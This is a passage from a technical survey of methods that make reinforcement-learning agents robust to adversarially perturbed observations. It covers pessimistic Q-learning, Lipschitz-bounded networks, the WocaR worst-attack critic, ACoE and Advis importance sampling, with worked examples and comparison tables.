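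$$\text{agent:}\quad \pi(\hat{s}) = \arg\max_a \min_{\bar{s}\in B(\hat{s})} Q(\bar{s},a)$$

In the adversary's problem, the state inside $Q$ is fixed and only the agent's action can change. In the agent's problem, the state inside $Q$ varies because each $\bar{s}$ is a possible true state. As the two-state task showed, sampling methods that score an action in the perturbed observation make an error. The agent's problem uses an expression that looks the same, but it is correct here. This expression defines a cautious policy, and finding that policy's worst-case value still requires the adversary's search.

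The agent may prepare for a state that the adversary could never have reported. Suppose a robot stands at position 5 and the adversary can shift the reading by at most 1. If the adversary reports 6, the agent considers every position from 5 to 7. The worst of these may be 7, which is 2 away from the true position, or twice the adversary's budget. Sun and Zheng prove a limit on the resulting loss for a version of their algorithm that plans with a full model, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ this limit includes a term that grows with the number of states, multiplied by 19,900.

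Unlike CARRL, pessimistic Q-learning trains its $Q$ function with the simulated adversary in place, so the values account for later attacks. The agent can also use earlier observations and actions to narrow down the true state. After each step, it works out which states it could have reached from the previously possible ones, and keeps only those within the budget of the new observation. For example, a robot in a corridor reads position 10 with an error of up to 3, so it is between 7 and 13. After it moves one cell to the right, it is between 8 and 14. A new reading of 14 allows 11 to 17, which leaves only 11 to 14.

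Exact sets of this kind are impractical when observations have many dimensions. Sun and Zheng instead use a recurrent network that predicts a few possible states or, for Atari images, a diffusion model that removes the perturbation. With these approximations, the guarantee no longer holds, since the true state may not be among the candidates.

They do work well against the attacks in the experiments. In a grid world with continuous positions and a budget of 0.5, the agent earned 176 under a gradient attack, while the ordinary DQN earned −53. Pessimism alone gave −71 and the predicted states alone gave 46, so the agent needed both to reach its score. In Pong, with a budget of 15/255, the agent with the diffusion model scored 19.3 under PA-AD. The cleaned images account for nearly all of that score, since an ordinary DQN that used them scored 18.8 without any pessimism. Each figure averages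 only 10 episodes, and Sun and Zheng leave open how an attacker could exploit or manipulate the agent's beliefs.

### Lipschitz bounds

The bounds that take the least computation use a single number, the network's Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$. In the subtraction example the constants are 1 and 2, so an input shift of 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2, the same range that the intervals gave. The bound from this product is never tighter than the interval bound, and it quickly becomes useless in deep networks, since just three layers with a constant of 10 each give $L = 1{,}000$.

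*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) avoids this growth with a policy network, SortRL, whose constant is 1 by design. Each unit adds fixed offsets to its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts them by size, and computes a weighted sum with positive weights that add up to at most 1. None of these operations can increase the largest difference between two sets of inputs. Perturbing every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ therefore changes each action's score by at most $\epsilon$, so the best action stays the best if it leads by more than $2\epsilon$. One ordinary pass through the network is enough to check whether it does.

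Such networks are hard to train by reinforcement learning, so Nie and colleagues train them to copy an existing agent and to increase the margin by which its preferred action outscores the others. The table shows average scores in the Atari game RoadRunner under a 10-step gradient attack. SA-DQN uses the 2020 penalty on changed actions, and WocaR-DQN trains with a worst-attack critic.

| Agent | Certified actions at 1/255 | Correct observations | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 5/255 |
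|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 60.20% | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 |
| WocaR-DQN | 98.41% | 44,156 | 44,079 | 3,490 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 99.42% | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 |
| SortRL | 99.98% | 43,697 | 44,596 | 40,905 |

The certificates cover only the smaller perturbation budget, 1/255. At 5/255, the scores are only upper estimates of the worst-case value. WocaR-DQN lost over 90% of its score at 5/255, even though nearly all its actions were certified at 1/255.

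A rate of exactly 100% would mean that the adversary cannot change the action in any state the agent visits. The agent would then keep to its normal course, so its worst-case value under that budget would equal its natural value. Published rates need careful interpretation, though. For SA-DQN on Freeway, Nie and colleagues give a rate of 100% at 1/255, but Sun and Zheng report that PA-AD reduced an SA-DQN agent's score from 30 to 20.1 with the same budget. The two tests presumably used different networks or scaled the images differently.

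A Lipschitz constant for $Q$ would make CARRL's calculation almost free, because no possible true state could have a value more than $L\epsilon$ below the value at the observation. But this subtracts the same amount from every action, so the agent would choose exactly as an ordinary DQN does. The constant may also be very large, or may not exist at all. In *Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation* (2024), Chen, Liu and Katz prove that

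$$L_{Q} \le \frac{L_R}{1-\gamma L_T}$$

for the optimal worst-case $Q$ function, where $L_R$ and $L_T$ are the constants of the reward and the transitions. The result requires $\gamma L_T < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the environment may therefore stretch the distance between two states by no more than about 1% per step. Walking robots break this condition whenever a foot hits the ground, since their velocities jump.

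The perturbations in this paper also differ from false observations, because they change the robot's true next state. Chen and colleagues penalise $Q$ networks whose outputs change sharply between nearby states, which encourages smoothness but doesn't guarantee it. They tested the agents with altered mass and friction. Their measure of worst-case reward rose from 1,266 to 1,943 on Hopper but fell from 6,619 to 6,041 on HalfCheetah.

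### From one step to a whole episode

None of these bounds accounts for where an attack at one step leads the agent next. CARRL's $Q$ values are calculated as if later observations will be correct, and a certification rate counts every step equally, whether changing the action there would have no effect or end the episode. Schott and colleagues stress that perturbations affect entire trajectories. One early change of action can take the agent to states where its scores are close together and further changes are easy. The RADIAL paper therefore warns that a high certification rate may not mean a high reward, and it proposes two measures that follow the agent through the game.

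The absolute worst-case reward is the lowest total reward found by an exhaustive search. At each step, the program uses the output ranges to list the actions that the adversary might be able to cause, then continues in a separate copy of the game for each one. The list may include actions that no perturbation can cause, but it never omits an action that a perturbation can cause. In a deterministic game, the absolute worst-case reward is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case value from the starting state.

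The cost depends on how robust the agent is. Freeway has three actions, and if all of them were possible at each of 80 steps, there would be about $10^{38}$ sequences to try. If the ranges left two actions open at only ten of those steps, there would be 1,024. (CROP, a certification method based on Gaussian smoothing, also searches a tree of possible actions.)

To calculate the greedy worst-case reward, the program follows a single sequence of actions. At every step it lists the possible actions in the same way, but takes only the one with the lowest $Q$ value. This requires one run of the game plus the calculation of the ranges, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

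The greedy rule loses the exhaustive search's guarantee. Its sequence is one of those in the exhaustive search, so its reward can never be lower than the absolute worst case that search finds, but it can be much higher. In the earlier example of the two roads, the greedy rule takes the safe road and gives a reward of 5, while the exhaustive search finds the 0 at the junction. Loose ranges can also make the greedy reward too low, because they let the rule pick harmful actions that no real perturbation could cause. The greedy reward can therefore lie above or below the true worst-case value. With exact reachable action sets it would be an upper estimate, because a real attack could then produce the whole sequence.

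The RADIAL paper treats the greedy measure as a good estimate of the absolute one. It compares the two over 20 runs of a RADIAL agent in Freeway, counting how often the agent won a point in only the first 80 steps of each game. A full game, in which an ordinary DQN agent wins about 34 points, gives the greedy sequence far more time to diverge from the worst one.

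## Learning a critic for the worst case

Output bounds show which actions an adversary can cause in a state, but not how much those actions reduce the agent's return when the adversary also falsifies later observations. An exhaustive search can measure this by trying every sequence of actions in copies of the game, but only for short games and fairly robust agents. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead combines the bounds with a learned value function. Its method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), trains an extra $Q$ network, the worst-attack critic, to predict the return that follows a state and action when an adversary attacks every later observation. Training the critic requires no trained adversary and no environment steps beyond those used to train the agent.

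### From observations to actions

A false observation does harm only through the action it leads to, so the method looks for the worst action instead of the worst observation. The reachable action set contains every action that some allowed observation produces:

$$A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s) = \{\pi(\hat{s}) : \hat{s} \in B(s)\}$$

Minimizing over this set of actions gives the same result as minimizing over observations, as the exact calculation does, and on Atari there are at most 18 joystick actions to compare.

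The definition needs a deterministic policy. A policy that draws its motor commands from a Gaussian distribution gives every command some probability, so the set would contain all of them. Liang and colleagues therefore apply the definition to the policy as it runs after training, when it outputs the mean command or the highest-scoring action.

The worst-attack Bellman operator updates a table of $Q$ values as follows:

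$$(\underline{\mathcal{T}}Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The current action $a$ is given, and the adversary can influence only the actions after it. In the next state $s'$, the agent takes the worst action the adversary can induce, instead of the action $\pi(s')$ that an ordinary $Q$ function would use. The same holds at every later step.

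Liang and colleagues prove that this operator is a contraction, using much the same argument as for the exact worst-case operator. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single limit, the worst-attack action value $\underline{Q}$. The policy's worst-case value in $s$ is the minimum of $\underline{Q}$ over the reachable actions in $s$.

In the two-state task where the adversary may lie only in L, the limit in both states is 5.5 for the correct action and 4.5 for the wrong one. The adversary can make the agent take either action in L but only the correct one in R, so the worst-case values are 4.5 in L and 5.5 in R, as in the exact calculation. In the two-road example, the operator gives the left road a value of 0 instead of 10, so an attack guided by that value would let the agent go left.

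### Training on recorded steps

The critic learns from steps that the program has already recorded, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. One update works like this:

1. Take a batch of recorded steps.
2. For each next state $s'$, use convex relaxation to bound the policy's outputs over $B(s')$. For a robot, this gives a lowest and highest value for each motor. For a DQN agent, it gives the list of actions whose upper bound exceeds the lower bound of every other action.
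3. Within that range, find the action $\hat{a}$ to which the critic assigns the lowest value. With joystick actions, the program compares them all. With motor commands, it takes 50 gradient steps.
4. Set the target to $y = r + \gamma\,\underline{Q}(s',\hat{a})$, or to $r$ alone if the episode ended.
5. Adjust the critic to reduce the squared difference between $y$ and its value for $(s,a)$.

The critic can be trained without any attacks taking place, because a recorded step shows how the environment responds to action $a$ in state $s$, and that response would be the same if a false observation had caused the action. The policy affects the target only through the range in step 2, so old data remains usable after the policy changes.

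The data must still cover the states that attacks lead to. An attacked robot may stagger into postures that it never reaches when it sees correctly, and the recorded steps then contain little or nothing about them, so the critic can only extrapolate their values. SA-RL and PA-AD avoid this problem because they carry out their attacks in the environment and observe the resulting states.

On the robots, the 50 gradient steps took about 1.68 seconds for a batch of 128 and accounted for 18% of training time. In HalfCheetah timings by Andam and colleagues, computing the bounds took less than 1% of WocaR-RL's training time, and optimising the networks took 84%. WocaR-RL took 2.1 times as long as ordinary PPO and about as long as ATLA for the same number of environment steps.

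### What a loose action set costs

Convex relaxation may admit actions that no allowed observation can produce. Suppose a recorded step earned a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the critic's values for three actions in the next state are 5, 3 and −4. If only the first two are reachable, the target is

$$1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$$

If the relaxation also admits the third action, the target becomes

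$$1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -2.6$$

One unreachable action has lowered the target by 6.3 and turned a good prospect into a bad one.

The error then spreads, because each target includes the critic's value for the next state, which may itself be too low. In the two-state task, no adversary can harm a policy that chooses correctly on every allowed observation, so its worst-case value is 10. Suppose the bounds are too loose to rule out the wrong action, and the critic starts from the correct values, 10 for the right action and 9 for the wrong one. The first update lowers the right action's value to $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$, the second to 8.29 and the third to 7.56. After ten updates it is 5.9 too low. In the limit, the right action's value is 1 and the wrong action's is 0, so the estimated worst-case value is 0 instead of 10.

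In general, if the extra actions lower the minimum by $\Delta$ in every state, the total error is

$$\frac{\gamma\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

This is $9\Delta$ at a discount of 0.9 and $99\Delta$ at 0.99. Loose bounds in a few rarely visited states do much less damage.

For robots, the range is also too wide because the program bounds each motor command separately, producing a box that contains every combination of the individual extremes. The policy might push the thigh and the knee to their limits under different false observations but never under the same one. A critic that allows this combination overstates what the adversary can do, even if each separate bound is exact.

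During training, WocaR-RL penalizes changes in the policy's output, which shrinks the reachable set and usually tightens the bounds. The estimate is therefore likely to be most accurate for agents trained this way, and it may be far too pessimistic for an ordinary network with wide output ranges.

### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

Liang and colleagues describe the critic as computing a lower bound on the worst-case value, and they contrast it with trained adversaries, which can make a policy look better than it is. The claim holds for the exact limit of the operator, because any extra actions that the relaxation admits can only lower it. But a trained network is not that limit, and several steps of the practical method introduce errors of their own:

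| Source of error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Relaxation admits unreachable actions | Too low |
| Gradient steps stop short of the critic's minimum | Too high |
| Minimum favours actions that the critic undervalues | Too low |
| Network fits its targets imperfectly or extrapolates | Either |

A single error that raises the estimate removes the guarantee. Fifty gradient steps may be enough in practice, and Liang and colleagues report that they converge to a good solution on the robots. But a neural critic can have several local minima, and converging to one does not rule out a lower one. This problem does not arise for joystick actions, because the program compares every action.

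The published description is also not entirely clear about how the action set was computed. The main text and the pseudocode use convex relaxation, but according to the implementation details for the robots, WocaR-PPO, the version built on PPO, used projected gradient descent to bound the policy network. A gradient search finds outputs that the policy can produce but can miss more extreme ones, so its range may be too narrow, which would raise the estimate. If the robot experiments did use gradient search, even an exact solution with that action set would not be guaranteed to be a lower bound.

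Andam and colleagues describe a version of the update that should reduce the third error in the table. This version selects the worst action with the current critic but takes that action's value from an older copy of the network. If the current critic undervalues an action by chance, the copy may give it a more reasonable value. However, the two networks share much of their training history, so their errors are not independent.

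Liang and colleagues compared the critic's values with measured returns on Walker2d and Ant. They trained three agents, ordinary PPO, PPO with the 2020 penalty on changed actions, and WocaR-PPO, and attacked copies saved every 20 training updates. The critic's values and the returns under attack followed similar trends, but their sizes were not comparable because the usual rescaling of rewards during training also changes the scale of the critic's values. For Walker2d, the plot of the critic's values runs from −4 to 2 and the plot of returns from 0 to 4,000.

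Similar trends are evidence that the critic responds to robustness, but they cannot show whether its estimates are above or below the worst-case value. The trend would look the same if every estimate were twice the true value. The perturbation budget also grows during training, so the early estimates are for a weaker adversary than the later ones.

A stricter test would convert the critic's values back to the original rewards and compare them with discounted returns under a strong attack from the same starting states. If the expected return under the attack fell below the critic's value, the critic could not be a lower bound. A higher return would not prove that it is one, because a stronger attack might still exist. In a small grid, one could instead compare the critic with the exact worst-case value. To estimate the worst-case value of a finished policy, one should hold the policy fixed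 and keep training the critic so that its targets can stabilize.

### What training with the critic achieved

The critic's main use is in training. WocaR-PPO adds the critic's value to the advantage, PPO's measure of how much better an action turned out than expected. The weight on the critic rises to 0.8 for three robots and 0.5 for Ant. A higher weight gives better returns under attack and lower natural returns. WocaR-DQN needs an additional $Q$ network to choose actions, and trains it on both natural and worst-case values.

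The penalty on changed actions also varies by state and is larger where the best and worst actions lead to very different returns, such as when the ball is close to the paddle in Pong. Liang and colleagues found that this weighting improved robustness on all four robots, but according to Andam and colleagues, the published code doesn't include it.

In the Atari experiments, each agent trained for 6 million frames and then faced three attacks with a budget of 3/255: a 10-step gradient search, a single-step attack on the best action's probability, and PA-AD. The table gives the lowest of the three average scores, with the natural score in brackets.

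| Agent | Pong | BankHeist | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −21.0 (21.0) | 0 (1,308) | 0.0 (34.0) | 0 (45,527) |
| SA-DQN | 18.7 (21.0) | 489 (1,245) | 9.5 (30.0) | 4,214 (44,638) |
| RADIAL-DQN | 13.2 (21.0) | 508 (1,178) | 10.8 (33.1) | 1,290 (44,675) |
| WocaR-DQN | 19.7 (21.0) | 754 (1,220) | 12.3 (31.2) | 8,239 (44,156) |

WocaR-DQN did best in every game, although it still lost 81% of its natural score in RoadRunner. In that game, the gradient search left WocaR-DQN with 38,720 points and RADIAL-DQN with 38,576, while PA-AD reduced them to 8,239 and 1,290. Testing with the gradient search alone would have missed both WocaR-DQN's weakness and its advantage. The ranking can also depend on the budget and the attack, since RADIAL did far better than WocaR in the RoadRunner test by Nie and colleagues at a budget of 5/255.

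On Atari, training took about 35 hours for SA-DQN, 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 18 for WocaR-DQN on the same hardware. Planning for later attacks therefore added little training time compared with RADIAL-DQN, the faster of the two earlier methods.

On the robots, Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-PPO with PA-ATLA, the alternating method that uses a PA-AD adversary. They trained 100 adversaries of each learned type against each agent and kept the worst result. The table gives each agent's lowest average return under any of the attacks. The last column is for PA-ATLA agents trained for only as many steps as WocaR-PPO.

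| Robot | WocaR-PPO | PA-ATLA, full training | PA-ATLA, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 3,840 | 3,085 |
| Hopper | 2,390 | 1,529 | 1,458 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 2,248 | 1,987 |
| Ant | 3,164 | 2,986 | 1,765 |

The two fully trained agents had natural returns within about 5% of each other on every robot. Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-PPO needed half as many training steps as the alternating methods and RADIAL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Their detailed figures for Hopper imply a slightly larger saving over the alternating methods, with 2 million steps for WocaR-PPO and 5 million for PA-ATLA. On Ant, WocaR-PPO used 7.5 million steps instead of 10 million.

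On Hopper, WocaR-PPO took less time than PA-ATLA because it used fewer steps, with each step taking about as long. WocaR-PPO took 2.3 hours, or 1.15 hours per million steps, and PA-ATLA took 5.2 hours, or 1.04 per million. The HalfCheetah timings by Andam and colleagues suggest that WocaR-RL also saves time per step. In their implementation, PA-ATLA took 1.8 times as long as WocaR-RL for the same number of steps.

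The results favour WocaR-RL as a training method, though it was much less robust in later tests on the same three robots with many more adversaries. The results are weaker evidence about the critic's accuracy, because training depends mostly on how the critic ranks the actions in each state. A critic whose values were all 1,000 too low would still rank them correctly, but that error would matter a great deal to a tester who wants to know how far the return can fall.

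### Estimating the loss instead

An agent that prepares for the worst in every state may give up reward when nobody attacks it. For this reason, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, estimate how much an attack would cost and train the agent to reduce that loss while still earning a high natural return. Their adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) compares two values of the same policy:

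$$\mathrm{ACoE} = V(s_o) - U(b)$$

$V(s_o)$ is the natural value if the observation $s_o$ is correct. $U(b)$ is the value under attack, given a belief $b$ about the true state. The belief assigns a probability to each state within the perturbation budget of the observation.

Updating such a belief from step to step requires the transition probabilities, so the practical method bases it on the current observation alone and adds up differences in reward:

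$$\delta(s_o) = R(s_o,a) - \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s'_o)\big], \qquad a = \pi(s_o)$$

The first term is the reward the action would earn if the observation were correct. The sum is the action's average reward over the states that could have produced the observation. The last term adds the discounted differences at later steps.

The belief depends on an assumption about how an adversary behaves. In the simpler version, A2B (adversary-aware belief estimation), a state is more probable if the policy would act very differently there than it does on the observation, because an adversary gains little from a false observation that leaves the action unchanged. Each state gets a weight of $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities in that state and its action probabilities given the observation. Suppose two candidate states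 have divergences of 0 and 2. Their weights are 1 and about 7.4, so their probabilities are 12% and 88%. If the chosen action earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and would earn 1 if the observation were correct, the loss at this step is 0.88. If every later step had the same loss, the total with a discount factor of 0.9 would be 8.8.

A3B, the stronger version in most of the tests, also accounts for other observations the adversary could have shown. For each candidate state, it runs a 50-step gradient search for the observation that would change the policy's action probabilities most. If the actual observation changes them much less, A3B gives the candidate a lower probability, since an adversary in that state would presumably have shown something more disruptive.

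This gives an expected loss under an assumed kind of attack, so the natural value minus $\delta$ is neither a lower bound on the worst-case value nor an upper estimate of it. Both beliefs measure an attack's strength by how much it changes the action probabilities, but the largest change is often not the most harmful. Belaire and colleagues list relying on this measure as a limitation, although it worked better in their tests than the alternatives they tried.

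They do prove that $\delta$ differs from the full ACoE by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,K\,\Xi$$

$K$ is the highest natural value in any state. $\Xi$ limits the total variation distance between two predictions of the next observation, one that takes the current observation as correct and one that uses the belief. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $K$ can be as high as 100. The bound is then $9{,}900\,\Xi$, which gives no information once $\Xi$ exceeds about 0.01. In a deterministic environment, even a slightly displaced observation can lead to two predictions that do not overlap, which makes the distance 1.

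The PPO version trains a network to predict $\delta$ and subtracts a multiple of the estimated loss from the advantage. Andam and colleagues count a second additional network, which predicts rewards in neighbouring states because the recorded data contains only the reward from the agent's actual state. WocaR-PPO adds one network. When Andam and colleagues tried ACoE, it had not converged after 2 million training steps, and they left it out of their comparison.

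In the tests by Belaire and colleagues, A3B agents did better under PA-AD than WocaR agents on all four robots:

| Robot | WocaR-PPO | A3B |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,148 | 4,478 |
| Hopper | 2,387 | 2,580 |
| Walker2d | 3,895 | 4,931 |
| Ant | 2,779 | 3,205 |

However, each adversary trained for only 500 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, or at most 500,000 steps, while Sun and colleagues used 2 to 5 million for a single PA-AD adversary. Some of these returns may therefore be too high. On Walker2d, the WocaR agent earned 3,895 here, whereas the best of 100 PA-AD adversaries had reduced Liang and colleagues' own agent to 2,722. The two agents came from separate training runs, so the attack may explain only part of the gap. The gap is about equal to A3B's lead on Walker2d and larger than its lead on each of the other robots.

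## Reweighting recorded trajectories

A worst-attack critic is an additional network to train, and its values are hard to check. Andam and colleagues proposed Advis (adversarial importance sampling) in 2026, a method that requires no extra network and no new environment steps. It takes the episodes that an agent recorded during ordinary training, gives more weight to those that an attack would have made more likely, and averages their returns. Importance sampling has statistical guarantees under conditions that Advis does not fully meet.

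### Importance sampling

Suppose a policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. Going left earns 10 and going right earns nothing, so the policy earns 8 on average. Another policy goes left only 40% of the time, and we want to know its average without running it. Left runs are half as likely under the second policy, so each gets a weight of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. Right runs are three times as likely and get a weight of $0.6/0.2 = 3$. If the first policy recorded eight left runs and two right runs, the weighted average is

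$$\frac{8 \times 0.5 \times 10 + 2 \times 3 \times 0}{10} = 4$$

which is what the second policy earns on average.

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, apply this to episodes with many steps. If $b$ is the policy that collected the data and $\pi$ is the target policy, the weight up to step $t$ is a product of ratios:

$$\rho_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{b(a_k|s_k)}$$

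The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the calculation needs no model of the environment. The ordinary estimator multiplies each episode's return by the whole episode's weight and averages the results. It is unbiased (its expected value is correct for any number of episodes) and consistent (it converges to the correct value as the number of episodes grows). The data-collecting policy must give every action a non-zero probability.

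The target policy can be the policy under attack. A known adversary $\nu$ turns $\pi(a|s)$ into $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, which can be computed for every recorded state, so reweighting can estimate the return under that attack without carrying it out. The policy has to be stochastic, because a deterministic policy under attack would rarely choose exactly the recorded action, and nearly all the weights would be zero. The estimate therefore describes the policy with its training-time randomness, as ATLA's running estimate does.

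### How Advis sets the weights

The worst adversary is unknown, so Advis replaces $\pi(a|\nu(s))$ with a pessimistic guess, $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a|s)$. For a robot policy that draws its motor commands from a Gaussian distribution, the procedure is:

1. Record full episodes with the current policy and calculate each action's advantage, which PPO needs anyway.
2. For every recorded state, use convex relaxation to bound the policy's mean action over all allowed observations.
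3. If the recorded action has a positive advantage, move the mean as far from it as the bounds allow. Otherwise, move the mean as close to it as possible. The Gaussian around the new mean gives $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a|s)$.
4. Divide this probability density by the one under which the policy drew the action, and multiply the ratios along the episode.
5. Multiply each episode's return by its weight and average over the episodes.

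For example, suppose the policy's mean is 0, its standard deviation is 0.5, and perturbations can move the mean anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The agent chose 0.3. If that was a good action, Advis moves the mean to −0.1 and the ratio is 0.87. If it was a bad one, Advis moves the mean to 0.1 and the ratio is 1.11. This gives more weight to episodes with many bad actions and less to episodes with many good ones.

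The rule in step 3 comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced RADIAL and uses the rule to bound a training loss from above. The loss is an average over recorded actions, so taking the worst probability for each action separately gives a valid upper bound. Importance sampling has a stricter requirement that the probabilities all come from a single target policy.

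### Why long episodes are a problem

Even with a real target policy, the weights vary enormously in long episodes. Take the same Gaussian policy and an attack that always shifts its mean by 0.1. The weights average 1, but their mean square at each step is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.1^2}{0.5^2}\right) = \exp(0.04) \approx 1.04$$

Over 50 steps this grows to $\exp(2)$, or about 7.4, and over 1,000 steps to $\exp(40)$, or about $2\times10^{17}$.

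In *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) divide the number of recorded episodes by this mean square to get the effective sample size, roughly the number of episodes from the target policy that would be equally informative. A thousand recorded 50-step episodes are about as informative as 135 from the attacked policy. If episodes last 1,000 steps, it would take $2\times10^{17}$ recorded episodes to match a single one from the attacked policy.

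A typical 1,000-step episode in this example has a weight of about $\exp(-20)$, or two billionths. The average weight is 1 only because a few extremely rare episodes have very large weights, and a realistic dataset will contain none of them. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, takes a less demanding criterion from a 2015 result. It requires a number of samples that grows like the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. That is still about 500 million episodes here.

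The mean squared weight grows quickly with the number of motors. If the attack shifts each command by 0.1, the mean over 50 steps is 7.4 for one motor, about 400 for Hopper's three motors, and about 160,000 for HalfCheetah's six. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the ordinary estimator's variance grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

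### The remedies and their biases

Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect it:

$$\hat{J}_{\mathrm{PD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \gamma^t \rho_t(\tau_i)\, r_t^i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ episodes. This adds no bias, as Precup and colleagues prove, but late rewards still carry nearly the full product. In the one-motor example with $\gamma = 0.99$, discounting shrinks the square of a reward by about 2% per step, while the mean squared weight grows by 4%, so the variance still explodes. It would stay bounded if the shift were below about 0.07. Advis also has an option to leave out the discount, because $0.99^{999}$ is only about 0.00004 and late rewards would hardly count, but this removes the protection.

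The weighted estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat{J}_{\mathrm{W}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho(\tau_i)\, G(\tau_i)}{\sum_i \rho(\tau_i)}$$

Here $\rho(\tau_i)$ is the weight of the whole episode and $G(\tau_i)$ is its return. This estimator is biased but consistent. With a single episode, the weight cancels and leaves the recorded return, so the estimate equals the natural value on average. With more episodes, it moves towards the target's value. The estimate therefore tends to be too high for an attack that lowers the return.

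A weighted estimate also cannot fall below the lowest recorded return. PA-AD gave ordinary Ant agents a negative return, but if every recorded episode earned at least 4,000, the weighted estimate would be at least 4,000 too. The estimate can also look stable while depending on very few episodes. In one of Owen's examples, from outside reinforcement learning, one of 10,000 simulations carried 43% of the total weight. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that neither the per-decision estimator nor the weighted estimator solves the problem in general. The per-decision estimator's mean squared error can grow as $2^H$ for episodes of $H$ steps, and the weighted estimator can need about $2^H$ episodes to reduce its error by a constant factor.

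Advis can also combine the two by dividing by the sum of the weights separately at each step. Precup and colleagues divide by one total for all steps, which gives an average reward per step rather than a return, so their consistency result does not directly apply. But the Advis version is an ordinary weighted estimate of the expected reward at each step, and it is consistent for the same reason.

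Advis trains on windows of consecutive steps instead of whole episodes to keep the products short. If the weight starts at 1 in each window, the calculation assumes that no attack occurred earlier. For example, false readings in one window may tip a robot so that it falls in the next. The first window ends before the fall, and the next starts from recorded data in which the robot is still upright, so the fall is never counted. This bias usually makes the estimate too high, and more data does not remove it. Advis can carry the weight over from the previous window, which reduces the bias but brings back the long product.

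Truncating the weights also biases the estimate. In the one-motor example, a cap of 100 would reduce the average weight after 1,000 steps from 1 to about 0.012, so the last rewards would barely count in a per-decision estimate. After 50 steps, the same cap would reduce the average by only 0.2%. The cap makes the per-decision estimate too low when rewards are positive and too high when they are negative. In the weighted per-decision version, it makes the weights more equal, which pulls the estimate towards the natural value.

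Andam and colleagues also increase the perturbation budget gradually from zero, reaching its full size after 75% of training. Reducing the shift from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the mean squared weight over 1,000 steps from $2\times10^{17}$ to 1.5. The policy should also be less sensitive by the time the budget is large. The gradual increase adds no statistical bias, but until the budget reaches its full size, the estimate is for a weaker adversary and is likely to be too high for the full budget.

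### What the estimate measures

Andam and colleagues describe their estimators as "unbiased (or consistent)" for the worst-case performance. The guarantees they rely on assume a target policy whose action probabilities sum to 1 in every state. Advis sets each probability separately, so they need not sum to 1.

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions for 50 steps, always in the same state. A earns 1, and B and C earn nothing. The policy's probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and perturbations can move each of them by up to 0.1. The natural value is 20. The worst attack lowers A's probability to 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.7 between B and C, for a worst-case value of 15. Advis also gives A a probability of 0.3 but raises both B and C to 0.4, for a total of 1.1. With unlimited data, whole episodes and no truncation, its estimators converge to these values:

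| Estimator | Limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,601 |
| Per-decision | 349 |
| Weighted | 13.6 |
| Weighted per-decision | 13.6 |

No policy can earn more than 50 in this task. The first two estimates are so high because the 10% excess compounds at every step, and $1.1^{50}$ is about 117. The weighted estimators divide out the excess, but this reduces A's probability to $0.3/1.1$, or 27%, which no allowed perturbation can achieve. Short windows reduce the inflation but don't remove it. Over ten steps, the per-decision estimate is 4.8, compared with a natural value of 4 and a worst-case value of 3.

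The same thing can happen with Gaussian policies. In the one-motor example with bounds of ±0.1, if actions within one standard deviation of the mean are good and all others are bad, the probabilities add up to 1.035, and over 50 steps the average weight grows to 5.6. If the good actions are the extreme ones, the total is 0.966 and the average weight falls to 0.18. If all actions above the mean are good and all below it are bad, the total is almost exactly 1 and $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ closely resembles a real attack that shifts the mean downwards.

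The underlying problem is that the mean in $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ depends on which action the agent took, whereas a real adversary has to choose the observation before the agent draws its action. The ordinary estimator therefore converges to a sum over all possible episodes, with each return multiplied by the product of its pessimistic probabilities, and this sum is generally not the expected return of any policy. Dividing by the total weight turns the sum into an average but does not fully correct it. Owen notes that a weighted estimator can handle a target distribution that is off by an unknown constant factor. In Advis, however, the pessimistic probabilities can add up to a different total in each state, so episodes that pass through states with a high total get too much weight.

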